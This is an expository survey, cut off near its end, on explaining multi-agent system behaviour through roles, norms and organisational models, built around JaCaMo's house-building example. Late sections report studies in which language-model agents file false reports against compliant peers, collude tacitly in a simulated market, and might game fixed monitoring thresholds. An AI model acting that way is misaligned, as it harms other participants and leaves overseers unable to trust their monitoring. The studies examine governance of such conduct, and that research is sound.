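# Explaining Individual Agents' Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems with Explicit Models of Interaction, Roles and Norms

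## Agents, roles, norms and explanations: the basic ideas

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence, act in a shared environment and influence one another. Designers often give such a system an explicit organisation by writing down which positions an agent can occupy, which duties come with each position and which messages the agents may exchange. These descriptions are mainly for coordinating the agents, but they may also help explain what an agent does. When an agent starts to act differently, the cause may lie in its own reasoning or in something that happened around it. An overseer, a person who must account for what an agent did or a tool acting for that person, has to find out which.

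Suppose a software agent that represents a building company has been idle and then begins to lay floors. It may have set itself that goal, a duty that comes with its position may have become active, or another agent may have sent it a request. Even inspecting the agent may not show which of these happened, since it will have the goal of laying the floors in each case. *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yan, Burattini and colleagues, gives the explanation that the agent alone can supply: company E laid the floors because it acquired the goal of having them laid. This explanation is true, but it leaves open where the goal came from.

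### The house-building scenario

Company E belongs to a teaching example that comes with JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. Giacomo wants to build a house, and one agent acts for him. Five more agents represent companies A to E. In the contracting phase Giacomo's agent opens one electronic auction per task, with a description of the work and the most he can pay, and the companies underbid one another. After some time it closes the auctions and hires the company with the best bid in each. One company may win several tasks. In the building phase the companies do the work in a set order. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Session Programming Multiagent Systems*, list ten tasks:

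| Task | Role | Time limit | Starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | site preparation contractor | 1 week | (first task) |
| Floors | bricklayer | 4 days | site preparation |
| Walls | bricklayer | 2 weeks | floors |
| Roof | roofer | 4 days | walls |
| Windows | window fitter | 2 days | walls |
| Doors | door fitter | 2 days | walls |
| Plumbing | plumber | 6 days | roof, windows, doors |
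| Electrical system | electrician | 2 days | roof, windows, doors |
| Exterior painting | painter | 1 week | roof, windows, doors |
| Interior painting | painter | 4 days | plumbing, electrical system, exterior painting |

If every company used its full allowance, the house would take 40 days to build. Yan, Burattini and colleagues use a version with eight tasks, in which windows and doors count as one task and all the painting as another.

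Company E takes part in both phases. It finds the auction for the floors, bids, and holds the best bid at the close. Giacomo's agent identifies the winner from the auction and sends company E a contract message. Company E then joins the building group as bricklayer but does not start work, because the site is not ready. When the site contractor finishes, JaCaMo's organisation software activates the bricklayer's duty and sends company E a signal. Company E adopts the goal, selects a plan for it and starts. The three possible explanations, a message, a duty and a goal of the agent's own, are therefore all part of the same causal sequence.

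### Agents and their environment

Boissier, Bordini and colleagues describe agents in *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems* as autonomous, goal-directed entities that perceive and act on their environment and communicate with each other. Autonomy here means that an agent decides for itself whether to believe the information or take on the task in a message it receives.

Company E is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, for instance that the site is ready. Its desires are its goals, such as having the floors laid. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted and is carrying out. The programmer writes the plans in advance and gives each one a triggering event and a condition for its use. When an event occurs, such as a new belief or goal, the agent looks for a plan with that trigger whose condition holds, and executes it. Because beliefs,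 goals and plans are explicit in the program, a BDI agent can report the ones that led to an action, which makes it a convenient starting point for research on explanation.

The environment is what the agents perceive and act on. In JaCaMo it consists of artefacts, which are tools or resources that offer operations to the agents and have properties the agents can observe. Each auction is an artefact with a single operation, bidding, and it displays the task, the maximum price, the best bid so far and the current winner. The building is also an artefact. In the course that Mines Saint-Étienne, a French engineering school, teaches with this scenario, company agents lay floors or build walls by performing operations on a simulated house. Much of the interaction happens through artefacts, and Boissier and colleagues remark in their 2013 tutorial that the code contains almost no direct communication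 between agents. An overseer who searched only the messages would therefore find the contract but not the bidding that led to it.

### Roles, norms and protocols

A role is a position an agent can occupy, with associated goals, duties and permissions. A norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to a role under stated conditions. For example, the bricklayer must lay the floors once the site is ready and then build the walls. Because the norm applies to the role, the designer does not need to know in advance which company will win the auction. A sanction is a consequence of breaking or fulfilling a norm. In one tutorial exercise, Giacomo's agent holds a new auction for a neglected task and bars the company that neglected it.

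An agent can be programmed to decide whether to follow a norm. The tutorial's companies never break norms, but that is a simplification for teaching. Boissier and colleagues explain that JaCaMo has an optional library of plans that turns each active duty into a goal. A programmer can leave the library out and let the agent weigh the duty against its own interests. The platform then monitors what happens and signals violations. The agent also chooses how to do its work. In *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) adopt a design principle from Jacques Ferber and colleagues that the organisational level should specify what agents do but not how they do it. An explanation that cites only the role and the norm will therefore be incomplete, even for an agent that follows every norm.

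An interaction protocol specifies which messages agents may exchange, in what order or given what information, and what the messages mean. In a common protocol for allocating tasks, one agent calls for proposals, others submit bids, and the caller announces the winner. The protocol determines how to read a message such as "Lay the floors for 2,000", which is an invitation if it comes from the caller at the start, an offer if it comes from a bidder, and a contract if it comes at the end.

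*Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) applies the same concepts to newer AI agents, arguing that explicit roles and norms support accountability and make behaviour more predictable.

The designer sets out roles, norms and task orders in a written organisational specification. The organisational state is how they stand at a given moment of a run: who plays which role, which goals are open and which norms are active. For example, "A bricklayer must lay the floors after site preparation" is part of the specification, while "Company E is the bricklayer, and its duty to lay the floors is active" is part of the state. Only the state had changed on the morning company E started work.

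The specification can change as well. Another exercise in the tutorial asks students to let site preparation and floor laying run in parallel. Company E would then start earlier though its own program is unchanged, and an overseer who compared only the old and new agent programs would find no difference. *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 position paper by Yan, Nardin and colleagues, adds the designer's requirements as a further layer. These explain why the rules exist, such as why site preparation had to come before floor laying.

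### Explanation as an answer to a contrastive question

In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues describe an explanation as an act of communication that should answer a question the receiver has. "Why did company E lay the floors?" is a poor question because it has too many correct answers, including every link in the chain and Giacomo's wish for a house. A contrastive question, of the form "why this rather than that?", names an alternative, and the answer is whatever differs between the actual case and that alternative.

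The three candidate causes seemed to compete only because the original question left out the alternative. Each alternative calls for a different explanation. Company E, rather than company A, laid the floors because it made the lower bid. It laid them this morning rather than yesterday because the site contractor finished and the duty became active. Company E had the same contract, role and program on both days, so none of these can explain the difference. It laid the floors rather than ignoring the duty because its program turns active duties into goals, which is a fact about the agent's own reasoning.

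A change in behaviour is a contrast between what an agent does now and what it did before, or was expected to do, in a comparable situation. Norms help establish what was expected. A breach of a norm contrasts with the case in which the agent complied, and Woodgate and colleagues note that such departures can guide the search for causes. They also report a view that following a rule or keeping a promise has no purely causal explanation, because the explanation lies in the force of the norm. This dispute matters less for an agent in JaCaMo than for a human being. The activation of a norm is an event in the program that affects other events, so it can be a cause, whatever one thinks about the authority of rules.

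Contrast reduces the number of possible explanations but does not always leave only one. If Giacomo's agent had sent company E a reminder on the same morning, both the reminder and the duty would distinguish today from yesterday. The overseer would then need to know what company E would have done with only one of them. Researchers also continue to work on contrastive questions about agents considered on their own, as in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026).

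### Cause, justification, responsibility, prediction

People who ask why an agent did something may want different things. An engineer with a fault to repair wants the cause, the factor that made the difference. A client or a regulator may want a justification, a reason why the action was right or acceptable. Yan, Nardin and colleagues distinguish the two, since a justification can show that a decision was good without describing how the agent reached it. Suppose company E's program ignored duties and laid floors wherever it detected a prepared site. The bricklayer's duty would still justify the work, even though it played no part in causing it.

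A third aim is to find the responsible party, the agent or person who must answer for an outcome. In one of Yan, Burattini and colleagues' examples, the deadline for the floors is 20 February 2026 and company E finishes on 25 February. The norm specifies whose duty the work was, but not why it finished five days late. If an impossible deadline caused the delay, some of the responsibility might move to whoever set it. Woodgate and colleagues consider it especially important to trace responsible agents in multi-agent systems, where an outcome can have many contributors.

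The overseer may also want to predict what the agent will do next. If company E started work because of its duty, it should start on the walls once the floors are down, because the bricklayer's norms cover both. If it started because it saw a prepared site, it may well lay floors on the neighbour's plot too, without a contract. Company E's behaviour on Giacomo's house and the justification for it are the same in both cases, so the overseer needs to know the actual cause to predict correctly.

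### Who can explain what in four kinds of organisation

How much of this an overseer can learn, and from whom, depends on where the organisation resides. Yan, Nardin and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

An emergent organisation exists only as a pattern in what the agents do. Ant colonies are the usual example. Abbas and colleagues describe the constraints as being inside the ants, and no ant represents the colony's division of labour. No member can explain the organisation, so an outside observer has to do so by inferring roles and rules from regular behaviour. The observer might label company E a bricklayer after seeing it lay floors several times. That label would summarise the behaviour, so citing it as the cause would be circular.

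In an agent-centred organisation, each member has some awareness of the cooperation from its own position. Company E could explain that it is laying floors because it promised Giacomo's agent that it would. Outside observers can also infer a structure from what they see. But there is no shared record to check these accounts against, and two agents may sincerely give incompatible accounts of the same arrangement.

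The designer of an organisation builds its specification into the agents' code in a form the agents cannot inspect. Company E would then have the goal of laying floors but could not represent that the goal comes with a role. Observers can describe the current state, and the designer can explain the requirements behind the specification. Someone who is both designer and observer can compare the plan with what happened.

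The house-building scenario is of the remaining, organisation-centred kind. Agents can access the specification while the system runs, reason about it and sometimes alter it. Designers, observers and the agents themselves can all give explanations in terms of both specification and state, and Yan, Nardin and colleagues consider this the most complete set of explanations available. These explanations may still differ, because each agent selects what it finds relevant. An agent with a narrow task may see only its part of the state, while a managing agent can appeal to the goals of the whole organisation.

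Little research has made use of these possibilities. Yan, Nardin and colleagues found in 2026 that work on explanation in multi-agent systems had concentrated on single agents and their mental states, and that no study had directly addressed the explanation of organisations. The closest work they found dealt with agents that justify their actions by norms, explanations within teams of humans and agents, and accountability. Their review was a short one in a position paper, so it may have missed some studies. Yan, Burattini and colleagues report a similar gap and propose a framework for explaining the house-building case from its logs, but all seven of them also co-wrote the first paper. Woodgate and colleagues, a separate group at Bristol, provide more independent support, as they also find that earlier work deals largely with individual systems or one-off interactions.

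Yan, Nardin and colleagues use a fall in an organisation's productivity to illustrate what this work leaves out. Some operators postpone a task, and a manager follows a new procedure. Each can accurately describe their own action and the intention behind it, but none of them intended productivity to fall.

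## How roles and assigned goals account for an agent's actions

An overseer who wants to explain company E's work by its position needs a specification precise enough to show which duties the company has at any moment. JaCaMo uses the organisational model Moise+ for this. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier introduced Moise+ in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (2002), using a football team as their example. Earlier models tended to cover either a system's roles or its shared plans. Moise+ covers both in separate parts and connects them through obligations and permissions.

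### The three parts of Moise+

The structural part contains the roles, the links between them and the groups in which agents play them. The football team has a defence group and an attack group, with roles such as goalkeeper, back, midfielder and attacker. An acquaintance link allows agents in one role to hold information about agents in another. A communication link also allows them to send those agents messages, and an authority link also allows them to control those agents. Specialised roles inherit the links of general ones, so the coach's authority over players extends to attackers. The designer also sets how many agents may play each role. An agent may combine two roles only if the designer has declared them compatible, as with the leader and the back.

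The functional part consists of goal trees, which Hübner and his co-authors call social schemes. At the root is an overall goal, such as scoring, and plans divide it into sub-goals in one of three ways:

- **Sequence:** the team brings the ball into midfield, then into the attacking area, and then kicks it at the opponents' goal.
- **Choice:** the defence passes to the left midfielder or to the right one, but not to both.
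- **Parallel:** a midfielder gains the ball while an attacker moves into a good position.

The tree also groups the goals into missions, which agents commit to. One mission is to gain the ball on the left of midfield and pass it to the left attacker. An agent with this mission waits until the ball is in midfield before trying to gain it, because getting the ball to midfield is an earlier goal in the tree.

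The deontic part specifies which missions each role must or may take, and during which periods. Midfielders must take the midfield missions. The goalkeeper may take the mission that contains the root goal, so it can decide to launch the attack. Once it does, its teammates' obligations apply. If a midfielder suddenly starts chasing the ball, the explanation may therefore be a decision the goalkeeper made.

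In the house-building scenario, the structural part contains the bricklayer role, the functional part contains the tasks and their order, and the deontic part obliges the bricklayer to take the missions for floors and walls.

### From a role to an active duty

Together the three parts yield a rule for working out an agent's duties. If agent *a* plays role *r*, the norms oblige *r* to take mission *m*, and goal *g* in *m* is enabled but not yet achieved, then *a* has an active duty to achieve *g*:

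plays(*a*, *r*) ∧ obliged(*r*, *m*) ∧ *g* ∈ *m* ∧ enabled(*g*) ∧ ¬achieved(*g*) → duty(*a*, *g*)

A goal is enabled when the agents have achieved every goal that must come before it. For company E, *r* is the bricklayer role, *m* is the floor-laying mission, and *g* is the goal of having the floors laid.

This rule is a simplification. The platform translates the specification into a simpler language of norms and obligations, which *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* introduced, and an interpreter applies the norms while the system runs. Hübner (2013), in *Moise specifications*, gives the translation, and it has two steps. An agent's role first gives it a duty to *commit* to the mission, provided that the mission still has room for another agent and still has goals to achieve. After the agent has committed, a general norm applies to each goal:

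committed(*a*, *m*) ∧ *g* ∈ *m* ∧ well-formed(*s*) ∧ enabled(*g*) ∧ ¬achieved(*g*) → duty(*a*, *g*)

Here *s* is the scheme, the goal tree as it stands in this run. It is well formed when each mission has the required number of committed agents or is already complete. The duty also has a deadline.

The extra step of committing to a mission matters for explanation because the agent itself takes it. A company that had become bricklayer but had not committed to the mission would have a duty to commit, but no duty to lay floors. An explanation that went straight from the role to the duty to lay floors would leave out the company's act of committing.

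Each agent's duties depend on the other agents' commitments, because the scheme must be well formed before those duties become active. Suppose the house scheme requires one company for every mission and nobody has committed to the electrical work. The site contractor then has no active duty to prepare the site, even though its task comes first and doesn't involve electricity. An overseer who examined only the contractor's role, goals and program would not learn why it was idle.

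The same conditions explain why an agent stops. Company E's duty ends when it has laid the floors or left the mission. Hübner points out that if it leaves, the duty to commit may return. An overseer who sees the work stop can therefore check whether the company has finished or abandoned its task.

### Comparing the state before and after

An inactive duty can become active only if at least one of its conditions has changed from false to true. The overseer can therefore compare the organisational state before and after the change in behaviour and list what differs. For company E the comparison looks like this:

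| Condition | Day before | This morning | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company E plays the bricklayer role | true | true | The company adopts or leaves the role |
| The norms oblige bricklayers to take the floor-laying mission | true | true | The designer edits the norms |
| Company E has committed to the mission | true | true | The company commits or withdraws |
| The mission includes the floors | true | true | The designer edits the mission |
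| Every mission has enough companies | true | true | Other companies commit or withdraw |
| The goal of having the floors laid is enabled | false | true | The site contractor finishes, or the designer changes the order of tasks |
| The floors are still unlaid | true | true | Company E finishes the floors |

Yan, Burattini and colleagues' explanation for the day before differs in only one condition. The organisation did not activate the bricklayer's norm because the goal of having the site prepared had not yet been achieved. At that point, JaCaMo's record for the floors has the status "waiting".

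Two events could have enabled the goal, so the overseer also has to check whether the status of the earlier goals or the version of the specification has changed. If the site has since been prepared and the specification is the same, the contractor's work explains the change. If the site is still unprepared but the new version lets the two tasks run in parallel, the designer's edit explains it. The record of the state has to include the version for the overseer to tell these cases apart.

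The comparison is also useful when no conditions differ. If company E had started a day early under the same conditions as before, no new duty could explain its behaviour. The overseer would then examine the company's own reasoning, its messages and the building site. When several conditions differ, the list gives only possible causes, and the overseer needs a further test to find out which ones mattered.

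Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, provides some practical evidence that an agent's program alone is not enough to explain its actions. He programmed two teams of agents, one without an explicit organisation and the other with Moise+, for a version of the computer game Bomberman in which each team tries to eliminate the other with bombs. In the Moise+ team, an explorer had one plan for finding an unexplored area and another for moving there. The organisation software gave it the next goal whenever it reported that it had achieved the last. Jensen found the code clear, but the relation between the goals was visible only in the specification.

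Jensen's explorers also stood still at times. When one finished exploring, its scheme ended, and it had to wait for a new scheme and a new goal. The explorer without an organisation immediately chose another place to go. An overseer would therefore not find the cause of the waiting in the waiting explorer's plans. However, Jensen was comparing ways of programming rather than testing explanations, and his observations come from a single game.

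### Tracing a failure from the organisation to an agent

The comparison starts from one agent whose behaviour has changed. Often an overseer first notices that the organisation as a whole has failed, for example because productivity has fallen, and does not know which agent to examine. Jonker and Treur (2021), in *From Organisational Structure to Organisational Behaviour Formalisation*, offer a method for such cases. They attach to each part of an organisation a set of dynamic properties, which are statements about how that part should behave over time. A role property relates what comes into a role to what goes out. For instance, role *r* should answer every request within ten seconds:

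for every time *t*: if *r* receives a request at *t*, then there is a time *t′* with *t* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t* + 10 at which *r* gives an answer

A program can check a statement of this kind against a trace, the time-ordered record of a run. A transfer property states that what one role sends reaches another role in the same group. Properties of the groups and of the whole organisation then follow logically from those of their parts:

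role properties ∧ transfer properties → group property

group properties ∧ properties of the links between groups → organisation property

Jonker and Treur's example is a factory. Division A makes components and division B assembles them into products. Each division is a group containing a planning department and a production department, and a third group connects the two divisions through their representatives. One property of the factory is that a client who requests a product will receive information about its progress. A simplified part of the tree looks like this:

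- **Factory:** a client who requests a product receives progress information.
  - **Division A:** after planning the production of components, department A1 receives progress information on it.
    - **Department A1:** it updates its plan when it receives progress information.
    - **Department A2:** it responds to each plan with a progress report.
    - **Transfer:** messages between A1 and A2 arrive.
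  - **Division B:** the corresponding property for assembly.
  - **Connection group:** the representatives pass information between the divisions.
  - **Links between groups:** division A's representative passes on the progress information that A1 receives, and A1 plans for the components that the representative learns division B needs. Similar links connect division B.

Suppose a client hears nothing. The factory property is false in this trace, so at least one of the four properties directly below it must be false. The overseer checks them and finds that only division A's property fails. One level down, the overseer finds that a plan from A1 arrived at A2 but A2 sent no report, so A2's role property has failed. Jonker and Treur require that an agent's own properties imply those of its role, so the agent in A2 must not have behaved as its role requires. If A2 had sent a report that never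 arrived, the transfer property would have failed instead, and both departments would have fulfilled their roles.

If the model is complete, a failed factory property means that some part has failed, but a part can fail without affecting the factory. For example, A2 might miss one report while the client gets the information by another route. When the overseer finds two false properties under a failed one, the tree does not show which of them caused the failure, or whether both did. The factory property can also fail while every property below it holds, which means the designer has left something the factory needs out of the model. Jonker and Treur mention diagnosis as a use of their method, but their paper is mainly a formal framework with constructed examples, so it does not show how well overseers would manage with a tree for a large system.

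### Agent-Group-Role and OperA

Jonker and Treur describe their factory using Agent-Group-Role, an older and simpler model by Jacques Ferber and colleagues. Agents play roles within groups and communicate with other members of the same group. The model places no requirements on how an agent works internally. It can explain why company E received a message from Giacomo's agent, since both belong to the building group. But it has no goal trees, missions or duties. Its description of company E would be the same the day before the work began as on the morning it began, so comparing the two states would show no difference. Jonker and Treur's dynamic properties are one way to add what is missing.

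OperA, an earlier model by Virginia Dignum, separates the organisation's requirements from the agents' own aims and uses a contract to record the terms on which an agent takes up a role. Two agents in the same role can therefore have different terms, which would help to explain why they behave differently. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) develops the same separation of roles and agents in a formal logic, without assuming that agents share the organisation's objectives. The logic can express that a role has the initiative for a task, meaning that it is up to that role to do something about it. It does not yet cover the order of tasks, changes in the organisation, limited resources or norms, so it cannot directly express that the floors must wait for the site.

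The main example, the Dutch gas market, shows how a change of roles can explain an agent's behaviour. The state, as monopolist, used to direct a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager. Liberalisation removed the monopolist's role and let the others make contracts with each other. A shipper may start negotiating with traders because the monopolist's role no longer exists, even if its own role and abilities are the same as before.

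### What a role leaves unexplained

A company can hold several roles at once, such as roofer and window fitter. Suppose both tasks become possible once the walls are up, and the company begins with the roof. Both duties are active, and the activation rule gives no reason why one should come first. The 2002 version of Moise+ lets the designer rank missions, which would settle the order, but Hübner's 2013 draft still lists adding this ranking to the formal definition as work to be done. Without the ranking, the overseer has to ask how the company chooses between its duties. A different difficulty arises if two roles oblige an agent to take the same mission. Either role would have been enough, so removing one would leave the behaviour unchanged.

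Sometimes an overseer can explain an agent's action only by considering two of its roles together. In the factory, one agent works as department A1 and also represents division A in the connection group. When it receives a progress report as A1, it passes the news to division B as the representative. Someone who observed only the connection group would see a message with no apparent cause. Jonker and Treur assume that one agent plays both linked roles, because otherwise information would pass from one agent to another without any communication between them.

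A single role usually leaves many actions open. Hübner and colleagues describe an organisation's structure as a limit on its agents' behaviour, within which the agents themselves must find actions that serve the common purpose. The goal tree narrows the options further, but it can still contain choices. The role of a back may explain why the ball went to a midfielder, but not why it went to the left one. A permission explains even less than an obligation. The goalkeeper's permission made it possible for the team to attack at that moment, but the reason for attacking then has to come from the goalkeeper.

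In an example from Hübner's draft, a group with up to five writers is writing a paper, and exactly one of them is needed for the bibliography. Every writer has a duty to commit to the bibliography until one does, and then the duty ends for the rest. This explains why somebody took the job and why the others no longer had to, but not why that particular writer took it, since all of them had the same role and duty.

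The agent's own methods explain much of the remaining detail. In Jensen's game, agents choose their paths with a search algorithm that adds a penalty for obstacles. With a penalty of 5 for a box, an agent will consider a detour of up to five steps to avoid blowing the box up. If an explorer takes a longer route to a destination set by its role, the penalty explains the detour.

Designers of organisational models leave such matters out deliberately. Abbas and colleagues report that one of Ferber and colleagues' principles is that the organisational level should contain nothing about the agents' minds or how they interpret the organisation. This lets very different kinds of agents work in one system, but nobody can tell from the specification whether an agent knows its role. Abbas and Shaheen (2015), in *MOS-2*, also list the possibility that the designer has built the organisation into the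 agent's code, in which case the agent will not know its role.

If company E were such an agent, its program might contain a fixed instruction to lay floors once the site is ready. Comparing states would still correctly identify the preparation of the site, because the instruction depends on it. The bricklayer's duty would have no effect while the system ran, although it might explain why the programmer wrote the instruction. If the designer changed the specification so that floors could be laid while the site was being prepared, a company that received its duties from the organisation would start earlier, but one with the fixed instruction would keep waiting for the site until somebody rewrote its program.

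## How norms account for compliance, and what they leave open when an agent breaks them

A company that receives its duties from the organisation can still fail to carry them out on time. Company E, for example, finished the floors on 25 February, five days after its deadline. The platform can show that this was a violation and when it happened. To explain the delay, an overseer also needs to know how the company made its decisions and what obstacles it faced.

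### The life of an obligation

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, set out how an obligation changes state during a run. They work with the language that JaCaMo uses for norms, in which an obligation has four parts:

obligation(*a*, *m*, *g*, *d*)

When its activation condition becomes true, the norm creates an obligation that agent *a* must bring about goal *g* before deadline *d*, for as long as condition *m* holds. From then on there are four possible states, shown here with company E. All the cases except the missed deadline are invented.

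| State | When the obligation enters it | Company E |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The activation condition becomes true | The site is ready and the company has committed to the mission |
| Fulfilled | *g* becomes true before *d* | The company finishes on 18 February |
| Unfulfilled | *d* arrives before *g* is true | 20 February passes and the floors are unfinished |
| Inactive | *m* becomes false while the obligation is active | Giacomo cancels the floors on 17 February |

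If the company finishes on 18 February, the norm explains most of what it did, because the duty became active and the company's program turns active duties into goals. If Giacomo cancels the floors, the company stops halfway without violating anything. Someone who looked only at the building would see the same half-finished floor as if the company had missed its deadline.

Unfulfilled is a final state, so finishing on 25 February does not turn the violation into compliance. Company E therefore worked for its last five days without an active obligation under this norm. Its goal may have outlasted the obligation that gave rise to it, as a BDI agent's goal can, or a second norm, such as a fine for each further day, may have kept it working. We cannot tell which from the norm about the floors alone.

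### Counts-as rules and sanctions

The floor-laying norm is regulative, meaning it directs what an agent does. A constitutive norm defines what an event means within the organisation, usually in the form "X counts as Y in context C", a formula from the philosopher John Searle. In Giacomo's auctions, holding the lowest bid at the close counts as winning the contract.

Constitutive norms affect explanations because they determine what the software records as done. In Jensen's Bomberman game, an explorer's report that it had achieved a goal counted as achieving it. If the building project followed the same rule, company E might lay the last board on 19 February but forget to report it until 25 February. The software would flag the same violation, but the overseer would need to look for a fault in the company's reporting, because the work was on time.

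Yan and colleagues write sanctions, which can be rewards or penalties, as separate rules with their own conditions. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the software creates a fine. A second norm gives Bob two seconds to apply the fine, and if he fails to, a further rule calls for his removal from the system. The lack of a penalty is therefore poor evidence that Alice complied, since she may have missed the deadline because of an emergency, or Bob may have failed to apply the fine.

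Sanctions can also explain an agent's behaviour to an overseer. Yan and colleagues apply their language to a plant that fills bottles with yoghurt, where a valve agent estimates how fast each liquid flows and a unit agent supervises the filling. Under a sanction rule, the unit agent orders the valve agent to start a cleaning procedure after three badly filled bottles in a row. The rule and the three violations together explain why the valve suddenly begins to clean itself. Yan and colleagues programmed this case but left trials on the real plant for later.

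A penalty does not prove that its target broke a norm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another in three simulated settings, and at first any report led to the removal of the agent it named. In two of the settings, misbehaving agents filed so many false reports that compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. An overseer should therefore check that a violation took place before using it to explain a penalty. This is harder when the norm is unstated and agents must infer it partly from the penalties they see, as a newcomer does in the simulated communities of *NormGym* (2026).

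### Why the norm cannot explain the delay

Company E's obligation to finish the floors was active when the deadline arrived on 20 February, and the floors were unfinished. This fully explains why the software flagged a violation. The norm cannot explain why the company finished on 25 February rather than 20 February, because it was the same in both alternatives.

The organisational state may still provide part of the answer. The tutorial allows four days for the floors. If the site became ready only on the evening of 18 February, a company that used all four days would have finished on 22 February, whatever it thought of the deadline. Only the other three days would need another explanation.

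If the company could have finished on time, the overseer has to know how the company treats norms. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of agent in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*. A norm-unaware agent doesn't reason about norms, and other software may have to block forbidden actions. The overseer then can't infer the agent's reasons from its compliance. A norm-aware agent can choose whether to comply based on its goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also consider which values a norm supports and take part in revising the norm.

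### When a changed fine changes the choice

An invented calculation shows how a norm-aware company might decide to be late. Company E can earn 600 euros by doing another job first and finishing the floors five days late. The fine for lateness is 1,000 euros, and the company believes there is a 50% chance that Giacomo's agent will impose it.

- **Fine of 1,000 euros:** the expected penalty is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 euros. The other job brings in 600, so the company takes it and is late.
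- **Fine of 1,500 euros:** the expected penalty is 0.5 × 1,500 = 750 euros. This is more than the job brings in, so the company finishes on time.

The company's role, duty, deadline and program are the same in both cases. An overseer asking why the company had become punctual would find the difference in the sanction rule. But the company would also become punctual if the fine stayed at 1,000 euros and it came to believe it had a 70% chance of paying, since the expected penalty would be 700 euros. The written specification would not have changed in that case, so the overseer would have to inspect the company's beliefs. The expected penalty explains the company's behaviour only if its program calculates it. A company that always puts its duties first would have finished on time under either fine.

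### A written ban compared with an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use a similar calculation as the basis for an experiment on collusion. Firms have no reason to collude if

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to enforcement, *S* is the loss a firm can then expect from sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. The wider proposal comes from Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. They argue that training and prompts cannot guarantee good behaviour, so the surroundings of AI agents should make compliance the more profitable choice.

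In the experiment, two language-model firms sell two products over many rounds. Each round, a firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. The firms do not exchange messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can collude by each leaving one product to the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rate every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each market becomes, compared with what independent competitors would do.

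The firms play under one of three regimes. The first has no governance. In the second, each firm's prompt contains a written ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that somebody may be monitoring its decisions. In the third, a program checks public market data against fixed thresholds and moves a firm from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profits in a round, and then to a suspension. A firm that spreads its production again can return to good standing. The models and the rest of the prompt are the same in all three regimes, and each regime has 90 runs.

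| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had little effect on average, and its effect varied with the model. In markets with two Grok-4 Fast firms, the mean rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini firms it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the rating in all six pairings of models. Announcing penalties was rarely enough by itself, since 81 of the 90 runs led to at least one enforcement action. In runs with a sanction, the first one took effect around the fifth round on average.

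The improvement under the enforced rules could have come from the fines, the advice to firms, or both. Each round, every firm under these rules received a notice with its current status and advice to diversify its production, while firms under the written ban got no such feedback. The collusion rating is based on the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the monitoring program uses, so a firm that learned to stay below the thresholds would get a better rating even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds and that a market of two firms is a narrow test. They used three small models from 2025, and newer models may respond differently to a written ban.

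Under the enforced regime, an overseer also has a permanent log that links each sanction to a rule and to the evidence for it. The log is much less useful for explaining why a firm keeps violating. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028.20 in penalties and faced a penalty rate of 100% of its profits, yet it had not complied in any recent round. The sanctions explain why the firm lost money but not why it had not diversified. To find out, an overseer might start with the plans and observations that each firm writes for itself between rounds.

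Ye and Steinhardt's simulations instead kept the norms the same and varied the agents. They trained some versions of one model on bad advice and insecure code, and others on good advice and secure code. Neither set of training data was related to the simulations, and all the agents had the same norms in their prompts. The agents with the bad training broke those norms substantially more often. An overseer who compared a violator with a compliant agent in these simulations would find the difference in their training.

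### Conflicting norms and values

Company E may also have been late because of another duty. Suppose it had promised to repair a second client's roof by 20 February and could not do both jobs in time. The two norms explain why it had to violate one of them, but why it chose the roof depends on how its program resolves conflicts between norms.

Yan and colleagues review several designs for agents that weigh norms when deciding what to do. In BOID, an architecture that treats obligations as mental states alongside beliefs, intentions and desires, the programmer fixes an order of priority. An agent that ranks desires above obligations is selfish, and one that ranks obligations above desires is socially responsible. Nu-BDI marks the steps in each plan that norms affect and chooses the plan that violates norms least. A BOID agent and a Nu-BDI agent could therefore have the same duties but act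 differently. To explain either agent's behaviour, an overseer would need to know the BOID agent's order of priority or the Nu-BDI agent's method of ranking plans.

Sometimes most people would want a norm to be violated. *Agentifying Agentic AI* gives the example of a driver who speeds to hospital with a partner who is about to give birth. Everyone accepts this, although the speed limit still applies. Dignum and Dignum conclude that a norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to violate it, because their violations point to the values they share. A record of only the speed limit and the car's speed would not distinguish this driver from someone speeding for fun. An explanation of the driver's behaviour has to mention the birth and the value of getting medical help in time.

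Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, try to make this kind of reasoning explicit in language-model agents that move through simulated traffic. Before an agent breaks a rule, it scores how legitimate the violation would be on a scale from 1 to 100. The score depends on three questions:

- Would compliance cause real harm?
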